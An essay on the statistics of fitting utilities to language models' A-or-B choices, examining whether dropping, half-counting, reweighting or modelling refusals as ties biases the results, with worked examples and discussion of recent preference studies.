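# Dropping refusals when fitting utilities to language model choices: a missing-data problem

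## From A-or-B questions to fitted utilities, and where refusals go

Researchers often use forced-choice tests to study the values a large language model expresses. They describe two outcomes, ask which one the model prefers, and repeat the question many times over many pairs of outcomes. They then use the answers to fit a utility to each outcome, which is a number set so that the difference between two outcomes' utilities predicts how often the model picks one over the other. The method comes from psychology and economics, where researchers have used it for about a century to measure human preferences.

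Sometimes the model chooses neither option. It may decline to rank two groups of people, or answer that both outcomes are equally good. Many studies delete these refusals and fit the utilities to the remaining answers. Statisticians call this complete-case analysis or listwise deletion, and have long known that it can be harmless or badly misleading, depending on why the data are missing. Language models add a further difficulty, because nobody observes the answer a model withheld when it refused, and the model may not have had one.

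### The question and the count

Several recent studies copy the procedure that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used in *Utility Engineering* to fit utilities to 23 language models. The prompt presents two options as observations about the state of the world and asks which implied state the model would prefer. Option A might be that "you" receive a kayak, and Option B that global poverty falls by 10%. The prompt ends with an instruction to respond with only "A" or "B".

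Mazeika and colleagues put each question to the model 20 times, ten times in each order. They repeated the questions because random sampling can produce different replies to the same prompt, and swapped the order because many models favor one letter. When they offered OpenAI's GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they cut it to $1,000. They read the constant "A" as a sign of indifference, and combining the answers from both orders gives an even split between the money and the car.

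If all 20 replies name an option, the share that name x estimates P(x ≻ y), the probability that the model chooses x over y. If some replies are refusals, the estimate depends on whether the researcher counts them in the denominator. For example, if 12 replies name x, 4 name y and 4 are refusals, the share for x is 12/16 = 0.75 when the researcher divides by the replies that name an option, and 12/20 = 0.60 when the researcher divides by all 20 replies.

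Mazeika and colleagues normalize their counts "to get a distribution over the two outcomes", so the two shares sum to one and refusals get no share. Their appendices on elicitation and fitting give no rule for replies that name neither letter, so their treatment depends on the released code. If normalizing means dividing each count by the number of replies that name a letter, refusals are dropped.

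Other studies are more explicit. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which compares 100 ladders of seven graded statements with a fixed pool of 30 reference statements, excludes unparseable responses from both numerator and denominator. This is equivalent to dropping refusals and gives 0.75 in the 20-run example. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) put each of 10,296 pairs of scenarios to a model 10 times and defined the probability as the number of choices for x divided by 10. A fixed denominator is safe when every run yields a choice, but otherwise each refusal counts against whichever option the researcher put in the numerator. In the 20-run example, this method gives 0.60 for x over y and 0.20 for y over x, so researchers must assign the remaining 0.20 before they can fit a utility.

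*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) normalizes the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers as its next token (the next word or fragment of a word), rather than counting answers. If the normalization covers only the two answers, it removes any probability that the model placed on the opening words of a refusal. This has the same effect as dropping refusals, except that no refusal appears in the data for a reader to notice.

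Dropping refusals also leaves fewer replies per pair, which can be a problem even when it introduces no bias. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a baseline model that answers "A" or "B" at random. Its average confidence, meaning the average share going to the more popular option in each pair, was 58.7% rather than 50%, because 20 random answers rarely split exactly ten to ten. If 15 of the 20 replies were refusals and the researcher dropped them, the same random model would show an average confidence of about 69% on the remaining five, so a language model that refuses often can look more decisive than it is.

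### Two models for turning shares into utilities

A choice model links the shares to the utilities. In the Bradley-Terry model, which *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) uses to place texts on a scale, each item i has a positive strength, and the probability that i beats j is i's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as the exponential of a utility u gives

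P(i ≻ j) = exp(u_i) / (exp(u_i) + exp(u_j)),

or equivalently

ln[ P(i ≻ j) / P(j ≻ i) ] = u_i − u_j.

The log-odds of choosing i over j equal the utility gap between them. A gap of 1 gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Conversely, if the model chooses i 75% of the time, the odds are three to one and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. Adding the same constant to every utility changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the gaps.

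The Thurstonian model, which Mazeika and colleagues use, treats each outcome's utility as a random draw. The utility of x comes from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the outcome with the larger draw wins. With independent draws this gives

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* fixes every σ at 1, so the denominator is √2. A gap of 1 in the means then gives Φ(0.71) = 0.76, close to the Bradley-Terry figure. The two scales are not interchangeable, however, and a gap from one model means little next to a gap from the other.

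Mazeika and colleagues fit both a mean and a variance for each of 500 outcomes, 1,000 parameters in all. A nearly even split between two outcomes can therefore reflect close means or large variances. If both standard deviations are 2 instead of 1, a gap of 1 between the means gives a probability of only 0.64. A treatment of refusals that pulls shares toward one half may thus shrink the gap, or leave it unchanged and increase the variances. Anyone who looks only at the means could miss the increase in variances.

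It helps to see exactly where a refusal would enter the calculation. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) uses language models to rank research proposals and fits Bradley-Terry strengths s by repeating one update until the numbers settle:

new s_i = w_i / Σ_j [ n_ij / (s_i + s_j) ].

Here w_i is the number of wins for proposal i, n_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j, and the sum runs over all the other proposals. A tie counts as half a win for each side. The same update would work for a language model's own preferences. Dropping a refusal changes neither w nor n. Coding it as a tie adds one to n_ij and half a win to each option, which pulls their estimated strengths closer together.

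### Which pairs get asked

Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about 20 times each. Mazeika and colleagues ask about 8,965 of them, roughly 7%, and choose these adaptively:

1. They start from a random graph in which each outcome meets two others, put those pairs to the model and fit a first set of utilities.
2. For every pair not yet asked, they compute the absolute difference between the two fitted means, and the number of comparisons in which the two outcomes have already appeared.
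3. They keep the pairs that fall both in the lowest 10% on the first measure and in the lowest 20% on the second. They relax the two cutoffs if too few pairs qualify, and draw up to 500 pairs, adding random ones if necessary.
4. They put the new pairs to the model, refit the utilities and repeat.

The procedure favors pairs with close utilities and few comparisons, because their order is most in doubt. The team tests the fit on separate pairs drawn at random.

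Dropping refusals can also change which questions get asked, because the algorithm selects the next questions using utilities fitted to the replies kept so far. Errors in the early utilities therefore affect later questions. Since the algorithm favors near-even pairs, many of its questions are about pairs where a handful of withheld answers could reverse the order of the two outcomes. If all 20 replies on a pair are refusals, the pair contributes nothing to the fit. If the software also doesn't count it as a comparison, the two outcomes will still look under-sampled, and the algorithm will ask more questions about them. Studies that ask about every pair, as *How AI Systems Think About Education* did with its 144 scenarios, avoid this feedback but still have to deal with refusals.

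### Replies that name neither option

A refusal is any legible reply to an A-or-B question that picks neither option, and refusals can mean different things. Suppose the question is whether to save ten people in one country or twelve in another. The model may reply that it will not rank human lives, that the two outcomes are equally good, or that the answer depends on something the prompt left out, such as the people's ages. In the last case, a fuller prompt might get a choice. Stated indifference implies that the difference in utility between the two options is near zero, but a flat refusal to rank them tells us nothing about the size of that difference without a further assumption.

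Unparseable output is different from a refusal. A blank reply, garbled text or an answer cut off at the length limit may reflect only a failed request. Studies do not always separate the two. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) keeps "invalid or non-forced-choice responses" and gives each option half a vote for every "unparseable" one. That label seems to cover both clear refusals and garbled output.

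*Utility Engineering* defines complete preferences as those in which, for any two outcomes, the respondent prefers one or is indifferent, and it allows that an agent might leave some pairs undecided. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) separates indifference from conflict, a state in which the respondent's own considerations pull in different directions and do not settle the matter. In its "50/50 response model", a respondent who must choose picks one of the two options at random in either state. Both states therefore produce the same even split, and a researcher cannot tell them apart from the choices alone. Another of the paper's response models allows a third reply, generic indecision, but this does not separate the two states either.

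How researchers code these replies can alter the data in ways that are easy to overlook. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) give an example in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, although their task asks for ratings instead of A-or-B choices. They asked four language models to estimate how people in each of 90 societies would rate the appropriateness of everyday behavior, such as arguing at a party, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. They instructed the models to write only the estimate. GPT-5 refused in words in 195 of its 82,935 calls (0.24%), while the other three models never refused.

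Some of those refusals contained a number within the scale, because GPT-5 declined to estimate the rating for the named society but offered a general estimate instead. A program that searched each reply for a valid number would have recorded that estimate as data, even though it answered a different question from the one the researchers asked. Eriksson and colleagues accepted ratings only from replies that consisted of a bare number. They separately counted another 84 GPT-5 calls that returned nothing, most of them failed requests. At these rates, a looser rule would hardly have changed the overall averages. But it could have changed the average for a given society and behavior, because the team asked for each estimate only five times and one misread number would have been a fifth of that average's data.

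The same study shows the effect of a parser losing many replies. Because of a fault, the first analysis of GPT-5 stored a rating for only 15.6% of the 67,340 calls in the main comparison, but the raw replies survived. After the team reread them, the average correlation between GPT-5's estimates and the survey rose from 0.21 to 0.27, and the spread that GPT-5 estimated between societies fell from 0.58 to 0.49 of the spread in the survey. Both changes are in the direction expected from averaging more replies, since noise weakens correlations and exaggerates differences. The results could therefore have shifted even if the lost replies were no different from the rest.

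An A-or-B test can produce a similar error. If a refusal begins "A choice like this is not one I can make", a poorly written parser would record the first word as a preference for Option A. Swapping the order of the options would spread these errors over both outcomes, so they would look like indifference.

### Three ways for an answer to go missing

Whether it is safe to drop refusals depends on what makes a run more likely to end in one. A classification that goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin distinguishes three cases. In forced choice, the cases differ in whether the probability of a refusal depends on what the researcher has recorded about the question, above all which pair it concerned, and whether it depends on the withheld answer, the option the model would have named in that run.

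- Missing completely at random: the probability of refusing is the same for every pair and for either answer. An overloaded server that returned a stock apology to one request in fifty would produce this pattern.
- Missing at random: the probability may differ from pair to pair, or with anything else on record, but within a pair it does not depend further on the withheld answer. In symbols, Pr(refuse | pair, answer) = Pr(refuse | pair).
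- Missing not at random: the probability depends on the withheld answer even after the researcher has taken everything on record into account.

The names are easy to misread, because answers can be missing in a strong pattern and still count as missing at random. A language model may refuse half of all questions about whose life to save and almost none about kayaks and coffee mugs. This pattern means the answers are not missing completely at random. It does not by itself make them missing not at random, because the researcher knows which pair each refusal belongs to.

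Suppose, for example, that in 100 runs on one pair the model would have named x 70 times and y 30 times, but it refuses 50 of the runs. If it refuses half of each kind, 35 answers for x and 15 for y remain. The share for x is still 0.70, so there are fewer answers but they imply the same gap between x and y. If it instead refuses 40 of the runs in which it would have named x and 10 of those in which it would have named y, 30 and 20 answers remain, and the share for x falls to 0.60. The refusal rate is 50% in both cases, and we can't tell from the counts for this pair which case occurred.

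Recording what refusals depend on is also not enough unless the analysis uses that information. Suppose a model always names the first option when it answers, as GPT-4o did with the car and the $3,000, but refuses in 8 of the 10 runs in which x comes first and in none of the 10 in which y does. Two replies then name x and ten name y. Pooling them gives x a share of 2/12, or 17%, which suggests a clear preference for y. Computing x's share within each order and averaging the two gives 50%, which is what the full set of 20 answers would have shown. The answers are missing at random, since refusal depends only on the order and the order is recorded, but the pooled figure is still wrong because pooling ignores the order.

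The adaptive choice of pairs also creates missing data, but harmlessly. Roughly 93% of the pairs in *Utility Engineering* have no replies because the algorithm never selected them. It selects pairs using only the answers it already has and some random draws, so the answers to the unasked questions are missing at random, even if the selection looks uneven. Refusals may not be missing at random, because they come from the language model, and whatever leads it to refuse may also be related to which option it would have named.

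Rubin's scheme assumes that each missing entry has a true value that wasn't recorded. A survey respondent who skips the income question still has an income, but a language model that declines to choose between two lives may have no preference between them, in which case there is no value to recover.

### Treatments in use

The table shows the results of seven treatments of the earlier example, with 12 choices for x, 4 for y and 4 refusals. The gap is the Bradley-Terry utility of x minus that of y, computed from this pair alone; a full fit would also take every other pair into account. Of the studies above, *Incoherent Values?* drops refusals and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* counts them as half votes. Eriksson and colleagues retried failed calls up to three times, but only for the three later models in their study.

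| Treatment | What happens to the 4 refusals | Share for x | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | They leave the data | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Half vote | Each counts as half a choice for x and half for y | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Tie | They form a third kind of result, with its own parameter | No single share | Depends on the tie model |
| Modal imputation | Each takes the pair's most common answer, here x | 0.80 | 1.39 |
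| Ask again | New runs replace them, perhaps with a firmer prompt | Depends on the new replies | Depends on the new replies |
| Model jointly | The fit also estimates how likely a refusal is, given each answer | Depends on the assumed link | Depends on the assumed link |
| Bound | All go to y, then all go to x | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.41 to 1.39 |

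## The case for dropping refusals

Researchers often drop refusals without giving a reason, though there are serious arguments for doing so. The elicitation algorithm in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) labels the two items in each pair with random letters, prompts the model with them in both orders and in several wordings, and adds a win for the item whose letter the model returns. It discards every other reply as unparsable, whether it is a reasoned refusal or stray characters.

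### A refusal does not rank the options

A refusal picks neither outcome, so it is not evidence that either has the higher utility. A researcher who keeps the refusal in the data must count it as a choice of one outcome or as a tie, and either way adds a judgment the model did not express. If a model replies that it will not rank human lives, counting that reply as half a vote for each life treats it as a judgment that the two are equal.

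The case for dropping refusals is stronger if the researcher only wants utilities that describe how the model chooses when it does choose. Refusals then fall outside the subject and need no correction, whatever caused them and whether or not the model had an answer to withhold. But the conclusion is also weaker. A finding that the model trades ten lives in one country for twelve in another would need the caveat that the model declines most such questions, and others could easily omit that caveat when quoting the result.

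Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) explicitly defend exclusion in *Mind the Gap*. They compared the stated preferences of 24 language models with the preferences revealed by the models' choices in concrete situations. For stated preferences, they asked which of two values, such as privacy or truthfulness, should take priority. They used 16 values and asked about each pair in both orders and five wordings, for 1,200 questions per model. For revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which each of two actions supports certain values. They ranked the values from each set of answers and measured the agreement between the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

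In one version of the test, the model had to choose one of two options. In the other, it could also answer that the options were equal, that its choice depended on the circumstances, or that it could not decide. These neutral replies raise the same problem as refusals for anyone building a ranking, though they are not quite refusals because the prompt offered them. They made up between 48.2% and 100% of the stated-preference answers, depending on the model.

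Mahajan and colleagues excluded the neutral replies from both rankings. They accept that "it depends" can be a valid position on a hard moral question, but argue that it lacks the direction a ranking needs. Keeping such replies would also have produced many ties, leaving no full order of the 16 values to correlate. They cite survey practice and a 1991 paper by the psychologist Jon Krosnick, who argued that people who find a survey question taxing often settle for an answer that is merely good enough. One such shortcut is to say "don't know" instead of reporting an opinion. On his account, some people who say "don't know" do have an opinion, so the reply shouldn't be read as indifference, but deleting it may also lose information about what those people think.

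When Mahajan and colleagues made Llama 3.1 405B pick a side in both tests, its stated and revealed rankings correlated at about 0.2. When they offered neutral options in the stated test and dropped the neutral replies, the correlation rose to about 0.7. It also rose markedly for the other models. They conclude that the neutral options filtered out weak comparisons, leaving answers that better matched the models' choices in the dilemmas. If forced answers to weak comparisons are mostly noise, a researcher loses little by letting the model skip them.

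This is good evidence for letting a model opt out, but it does not compare dropping neutral replies with keeping them. Neither stated ranking includes neutral replies, because the forced version did not offer them and the team removed them from the other. A half-vote rule or a model of ties might have worked as well as dropping them, or better. Dropping them also stopped working when the dilemmas offered neutral options too. Some Mistral models then gave neutral replies to nearly every dilemma, and for many models the correlation fell to around zero or below. Mahajan and colleagues recommend modeling neutrality explicitly instead of discarding it.

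### How refusals drop out of the likelihood

Dropping refusals can be harmless even if every one of them hides an answer. To see why, take a pair of outcomes i and j. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is i, counting answers it withholds, and let a be the probability that it gives its answer instead of refusing. Assume that a may differ from pair to pair but is the same whether the answer is i or j. A run can then end in three ways:

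- The model names i, with probability p × a.
- The model names j, with probability (1 − p) × a.
- The model refuses, with probability p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − a) = 1 − a.

The last line adds up the two answers that a refusal could hide, and p cancels. The number of refusals therefore carries information about a but none about p. If the model names i in w_i runs, names j in w_j runs and refuses in m runs, the likelihood of those counts is proportional to

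[ p^w_i × (1 − p)^w_j ] × [ a^(w_i + w_j) × (1 − a)^m ].

In the earlier example, with 12 choices for x, 4 for y and 4 refusals, the first bracket is p¹²(1 − p)⁴, which peaks at p = 12/16 = 0.75. The second is a¹⁶(1 − a)⁴, which peaks at a = 16/20 = 0.80. With 400 refusals instead of 4, the estimate of a would fall to about 0.04 and the estimate of p would stay at 0.75.

The same split holds for the whole data set. The researcher multiplies the likelihoods of all the pairs and replaces each p with the Bradley-Terry or Thurstonian formula. The utilities appear only in the first kind of bracket, so the same values maximize both the full likelihood and the likelihood of the answers alone. Statisticians call missing data of this kind ignorable.

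However, ignoring refusals can waste information. If a model refuses more often when two outcomes are close in utility, its refusal rates carry information about how far apart the utilities are. A fit that used this information correctly would be more precise, although a fit to the answers alone would still tend toward the right values.

### What the argument assumes

The cancellation works only if a is the same for both answers, and the counts for a pair cannot show whether it is. This assumption is easier to defend within finer groups of runs, such as those with the same pair, order and wording, provided the analysis keeps the groups separate.

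It also needs the utility model to be correct. When no set of utilities reproduces every pair's share, the fit is a compromise in which pairs with more answers have more influence, so dropping refusals can shift the utilities even if each share is right. Suppose a model picks x over y in 73% of runs, y over z in 73%, and x over z in 62%. The first two shares imply a utility gap of 2 between x and z, while the third implies a gap of 0.5. With 100 answers on each pair, the Bradley-Terry fit gives a gap of 1.0. If the model instead refuses 80 of the 100 questions about x and z, regardless of which answer it would have given, the expected share among the remaining 20 is still 62%, but the fitted gap grows to about 1.6.

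Such compromises may be common. The title of *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* states its central claim, and if that claim is right, a single utility for each outcome is an approximation. Several orderings could also undermine the assumption about a, because if a model refuses mostly in runs that follow one particular ordering, refusing is related to the answer it would have given.

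Finally, the answered pairs must connect all the outcomes. A model might compare sums of money with one another and numbers of lives with one another, but refuse every question that sets money against lives. A researcher could then add 10 to the utility of every sum of money without changing any prediction about the answered pairs. The data therefore contain no exchange rate between money and lives, although software that adds a prior or a penalty to the fit will still return one. The Bradley-Terry model also requires that, however the researcher divides the outcomes into two groups, each group wins at least one comparison against the other. Otherwise, some fitted gap will grow without limit.

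*Mind the Gap* shows how refusals can leave too few answered pairs to link all the values being compared. Linking 16 values takes at least 15 answered pairs. A model that gives neutral replies to more than 99% of 1,200 questions leaves fewer than 12 answers, which is too few for any method to place all 16 values on one scale. Mahajan and colleagues left models with neutrality rates above 99% out of their correlations.

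### When refusals are rare

A researcher with few refusals can tolerate some failure of these assumptions. Suppose a fraction r of the runs on a pair are refusals, x has share s among the answers, and x would have had share q among the withheld answers. The share of x over all runs is

(1 − r)s + rq,

which differs from s by r × |q − s|, and so by no more than r. If the model refuses 2% of the runs on a pair, dropping them moves that pair's share by at most two percentage points.

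In *GYROval*, for example, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) presented 20 language models with 225 short scenarios about subjects such as family, work and the arts. Each scenario offers two acceptable courses of action, one at each end of a value scale that runs either from sacred to secular or from obedient to emancipative. A model's score is the share of its answers at one end. Most models answered each scenario 30 times, and three answered 50 times.

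Of the 148,500 replies in the main English run, 2,658 (1.79%) named neither option. The rate was 2.07% in a Russian version and 2.53% in a run at a different sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are. Nearly all of these replies were blank or unparseable. The team counted 51 explicit refusals in the English run, about one in 2,900 replies, and none in the other two.

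Didenko and colleagues excluded all such replies. They point out that refusals partly reflect regulation and safety policies, which differ between jurisdictions, and warn against treating a refusal as a sign of a model's values. This adds to the argument from meaning, since a refusal may be evidence about a company's legal position rather than about how its model ranks the options.

They then checked whether exclusion mattered. Their main measure, Kendall's W, shows how closely the ranking of the models agrees across conditions, such as whether the model advises someone or acts for them, and equals 1 when the rankings are identical. When they replaced each unusable reply with the most common answer to the same question, no value of W changed by more than 0.0051. They also varied how they averaged the runs, whether they kept a duplicated scenario, and whether they left out scenarios with fewer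 than five valid runs. The widest range of W these choices produced was 0.7161 to 0.7406. They report that their main conclusions held in all 48 variants, which include the different treatments of refusals.

The check's imputation filled only 1,518 of the 2,658 unusable English replies. The other 1,140 match the 38 cases in which a model gave no usable answer to a scenario in any of its 30 runs (38 × 30 = 1,140). These cases had no most common answer to copy, so the check apparently skipped them, leaving out the most concentrated 43% of the missing replies. Alice AI LLM, YandexGPT and YandexGPT-Lite accounted for 11 cases each, and gpt-oss-120b for the other five. Although the overall rate of missing replies was below 2%, each of the first three models lost almost 5% of the scenarios entirely.

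Modal imputation is also a weak test, because it assumes that the withheld answers resemble the kept ones. And W compares only the rankings of models, which can stay the same when their scores change. Still, with only 51 in 148,500 replies, explicit refusals alone are unlikely to have changed the overall results. It is less clear how often other studies will have so few. GYROval uses everyday choices between acceptable options, while tests that trade lives against lives are more likely to lead to refusals. The prompt also matters, as the neutrality rates in *Mind the Gap* show.

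### Refusals as random failures

If refusals were missing completely at random, dropping them would make the fitted utilities less precise but would not bias them. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, come close to treating refusals this way. Their framework estimates language models' ability from right and wrong answers to benchmark questions, using only the answers present in the data. They list safety refusals with slow connections and exceeded rate limits as causes of empty responses, and simulate all of them as missing completely at random because of their "external nature".

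Rate limits cut off whichever question comes next, so the answers they remove are missing completely at random. Safety refusals depend on the content of the question, so a researcher can usually assume at most that those answers are missing at random, given the pair. Qu and colleagues cite questions that trigger safety mechanisms as a reason for simulating answers that are missing *not* at random.

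Their simulations are useful whatever the label. By default they generated answers from 1,000 artificial models to 1,000 questions, and repeated each design 50 times. The probability of a right answer depended on the model's ability and on how easy and how discriminating the question was. They then deleted answers in three ways:

- For answers missing completely at random, they deleted up to 80% of the table by chance. Accuracy fell as the missing rate rose, and the methods they compared did about equally well, apart from one package that was poor throughout.
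- For answers missing at random, they made deletion more likely toward the later rows and columns of the table. The results were similar.
- For answers missing not at random, they picked some questions by chance and deleted every wrong answer to them. A standard package called mirt failed to produce estimates. The team reports that its own method still recovered the rankings and the underlying scores well.

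The last result does not show that dropping refusals is safe for fitting utilities when missingness depends on the answer. The deletion affected only randomly chosen questions, and the models could still be ranked by their right and wrong answers to the others. At an affected question, every remaining answer is right, however hard the question was. Similarly, if a preference study is missing every choice of one option in a pair, the other option appears to win every time. A researcher fitting utilities wants to know the gaps between the outcomes themselves, which a good ranking of the models that answered does not provide.

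### Dropping and reweighting

A more careful version of this approach drops the refusals and weights the remaining answers to stand in for them. If the model answers a certain kind of question only one time in five, each of those answers gets a weight of five. In the earlier example, the model that always names the first option refused in 8 of the 10 runs with x first and in none of the 10 runs with y first. With weighting, its two answers for x count as ten, against ten for y, and the share for x rises from 17% back to 50%.

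Weighting also corrects the fit in the example with x, y and z. Each of the 20 remaining answers about x and z gets a weight of five, so the pair regains the influence of 100 answers and the fitted gap returns to 1.0. The share of answers choosing x over z does not change, because all the pair's answers have the same weight. When refusal depends only on the pair, reweighting matters only because the utility model is imperfect.

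Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, work out the theory for a related problem, estimating an average human rating when many ratings are missing. They combine weights with a prediction of each missing rating. For n items, their estimate of the average is

(1/n) Σ [ μ̂ + R(Y − μ̂)/π̂ ],

where Y is the rating, R is 1 if someone gave it and 0 if not, μ̂ is the rating predicted from recorded features, and π̂ is the estimated probability that someone would give it. Every item contributes its prediction. Items with a rating also contribute the prediction's error, weighted up to cover similar items without one. Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust, because with enough data it is correct if either the predictions or the probabilities are correct.

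The method requires that ratings be missing at random given the recorded features, and that every kind of item have a nonzero chance of having its rating observed. In a preference study, the researcher would have to record whatever drives refusals, such as the pair, the order and the wording, and get at least some answers for every kind of question.

Zeng and colleagues tested the doubly robust estimator on 81,937 messages from 9,808 conversation trees, which people had rated for quality, creativity, humor and toxicity. They knew the true averages from the full set of ratings, so they hid some ratings by a rule based on each message's content and tried to recover the averages. Dropping the messages with hidden ratings gave biased estimates, with confidence intervals that did not contain the true averages. The doubly robust estimates were closer. For humor, though, their confidence interval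 contained the true average only when the team accounted for similarity between messages in the same conversation instead of treating them as independent.

The same caution applies to repeated runs of one question. Didenko and colleagues collected at least 6,338 replies from each model, but their runs were so consistent that these replies typically carried about as much information as 227 independent ones. Weighting can correct the average of such data but does not add evidence.

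Zeng and colleagues used a separate simulation, with a true average of 5, to show what happens when the researcher gets the models wrong. The table gives the mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Correctly specified | Predictions alone | Weights alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Predictions only | 0.056 | 2.70 | 0.056 |
| Weights only | 2.04 | 0.056 | 0.057 |
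| Neither | 2.06 | 2.69 | 2.58 |

The doubly robust estimate works if either of its two models is correct. If both are wrong, it is off by about 1.6 on a typical run and does worse than the predictions alone. Zeng and colleagues also warn that the estimator can be unstable when the probability of a response is close to zero. If a language model refuses 19 of 20 runs on a pair, its one answer gets a weight of 20, so a single random reply determines the pair's share.

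In both the experiment with real messages and the simulation, the team made data go missing by rules that satisfied the method's central assumption, that refusals depend only on recorded features. The results therefore show that weights work when the assumption holds, but not that it holds for real refusals. In the earlier example, the model would have named x in 70 of 100 runs and y in 30, but it refused in 40 of the x runs and 10 of the y runs. Half the answers remain, so each gets a weight of two. The 30 answers for x count as 60 and the 20 for y count as 40, so the share for x is still 60% instead of 70%.

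## The case for reading a refusal as an answer

A refusal may itself be the model's answer, although dropping and weighting both treat it as missing data. If it is an answer, the researcher has to work out what it means and how to include it in the choice model. The model may be indifferent between the two options, prefer declining to naming either, or have no ranking of them. Each reading requires a different formula, so the same replies can produce very different utilities.

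### Half votes for indifference

The half-vote rule suits a refusal that expresses indifference. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* applies the rule to every unparseable reply. The paper fits Thurstonian utilities to the choices of seven language models in four domains: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. In the first three, each outcome is a number of lives saved, such as 1,000 people of one religion or 60 giant pandas.

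The team held out 5% of the pairs in each domain to test the fit. Across the 28 combinations of model and domain, the utilities predicted the choices on these pairs with an average accuracy of 0.944 (range 0.889 to 1.000). The utilities therefore describe the choices well, but this result does not test the half-vote rule, because all 28 fits used it and there was no comparison with dropping unparseable replies. If such replies were rare, any rule would have done about as well.

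High accuracy is also weak evidence that a fit is right about the pairs a model is most likely to refuse. Kimi K2.5, for example, had utilities of 2.29, 2.15 and 2.05 for saving 1,000 Hindus, 1,000 atheists and 1,000 Muslims, and −2.27 for saving one Christian. The number of lives seems to matter far more than the religion, so a fit could predict most of the choices from the number of lives alone, however it handled a refusal to rank two religions.

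Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose between x and y 100 times, and it names x in 30 runs, names y in 10 and refuses in 60. Dropping the refusals gives x a share of 30/40 = 0.75 and a Bradley-Terry gap of ln 3 = 1.10. Counting each refusal as half a vote for each option adds 30 to both sides, which lowers the share to 60/100 = 0.60 and the gap to ln 1.5 = 0.41.

Half votes are an assumption about the withheld answers, though they may look cautious because they favor neither option. If the 60 refusals hide answers, half votes give the same result as assuming that 30 were for x and 30 for y. Dropping the refusals gives the same result as assuming 45 and 15. Neither method is a neutral default, and nothing in the counts supports an even split over the three-to-one split that the model showed when it answered.

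The remaining answers give a rough check on whether a model refuses because it is indifferent. If it does, we would expect its other replies on the same pair to split about evenly, averaged over the two orders. A three-to-one split is evidence against indifference but doesn't rule it out, since a model could be indifferent in some runs and not in others. Comparisons with a third outcome give another check. If the model picks x over z in 73% of runs and y over z in 50%, the Bradley-Terry model implies a utility gap of 1 between x and y, whereas indifference would imply no gap.

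The rule also makes the utilities depend on how willing the model is to answer. If the model refused 95% of the questions about x and y and kept the same three-to-one split in the rest, counting refusals as half votes would shrink the gap from 1.10 to 0.05. This matters more if refusals cluster on sensitive comparisons than if they are equally common on every pair, which would shrink all the gaps together.

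Exchange rates show the problem. Mazeika and colleagues estimate how many units of one good a model treats as equal to one unit of another by fitting a curve to each good's utilities,

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of units. Suppose a = 1 for lives saved in two countries, and saving any number of people in the first country has a utility 1.10 higher than saving the same number in the second. One life in the first country then has the same utility as three in the second, because ln 3 = 1.10. Now suppose the model answers every question that compares numbers within one country but refuses 60% of those that compare the two countries. If the researcher uses half votes and fits the cross-country gap from those direct comparisons, the gap falls to 0.41 and the exchange rate to 1.5. A developer who trained the model to refuse more often would seem to have made it fairer, even if its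 remaining answers had not changed.

Counting a refusal as half a vote for each option can keep the utility estimate finite. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* asked its preference questions at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same reply each time. Suppose a model picks x whenever x is listed first and refuses whenever y is. Dropping the refusals gives x a share of 1.00, which no finite Bradley-Terry gap fits on that pair alone. Half votes give x a share of 0.75, which a finite gap does fit, but the researcher chose the value of half a vote rather than learning it from the model.

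The same study handles ties differently in its main experiment. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, after the team told them in the prompt that a winning entry would fund an outcome with either a high or a low utility for that model. Panels of three language models then compared the entries. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons (4,535) ended in a tie, and the team left these out. The high-utility side won about 51.2% of the rest. Counting each tie as half a win would have given roughly 50.6%, so the choice made little difference here. Still, a declared tie is clearer evidence of equality than a reply that does not parse, yet the team dropped the ties and split the unparseable replies evenly between the two options.

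### Choice models with room for ties

The Bradley-Terry model gives a tie no probability at all, so a researcher who believes that refusals express indifference needs a model that allows for them. The two standard extensions date from 1967 and 1970. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added a threshold, θ, which is at least 1:

P(i ≻ j) = exp(u_i) / (exp(u_i) + θ exp(u_j)),

P(tie) = 1 − P(i ≻ j) − P(j ≻ i).

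One way to understand the formula is that each run adds random noise to the difference u_i − u_j. The model names an option only if the noisy difference is larger than ln θ in either direction, and otherwise it reports a tie. When θ = 1, the threshold is zero and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Roger Davidson instead gave the tie its own term, with a weight ν that is zero or more:

P(i ≻ j) = exp(u_i) / D,

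P(tie) = ν exp((u_i + u_j)/2) / D,

D = exp(u_i) + exp(u_j) + ν exp((u_i + u_j)/2).

Ties are most likely when the two utilities are equal, in which case their probability is ν / (2 + ν).

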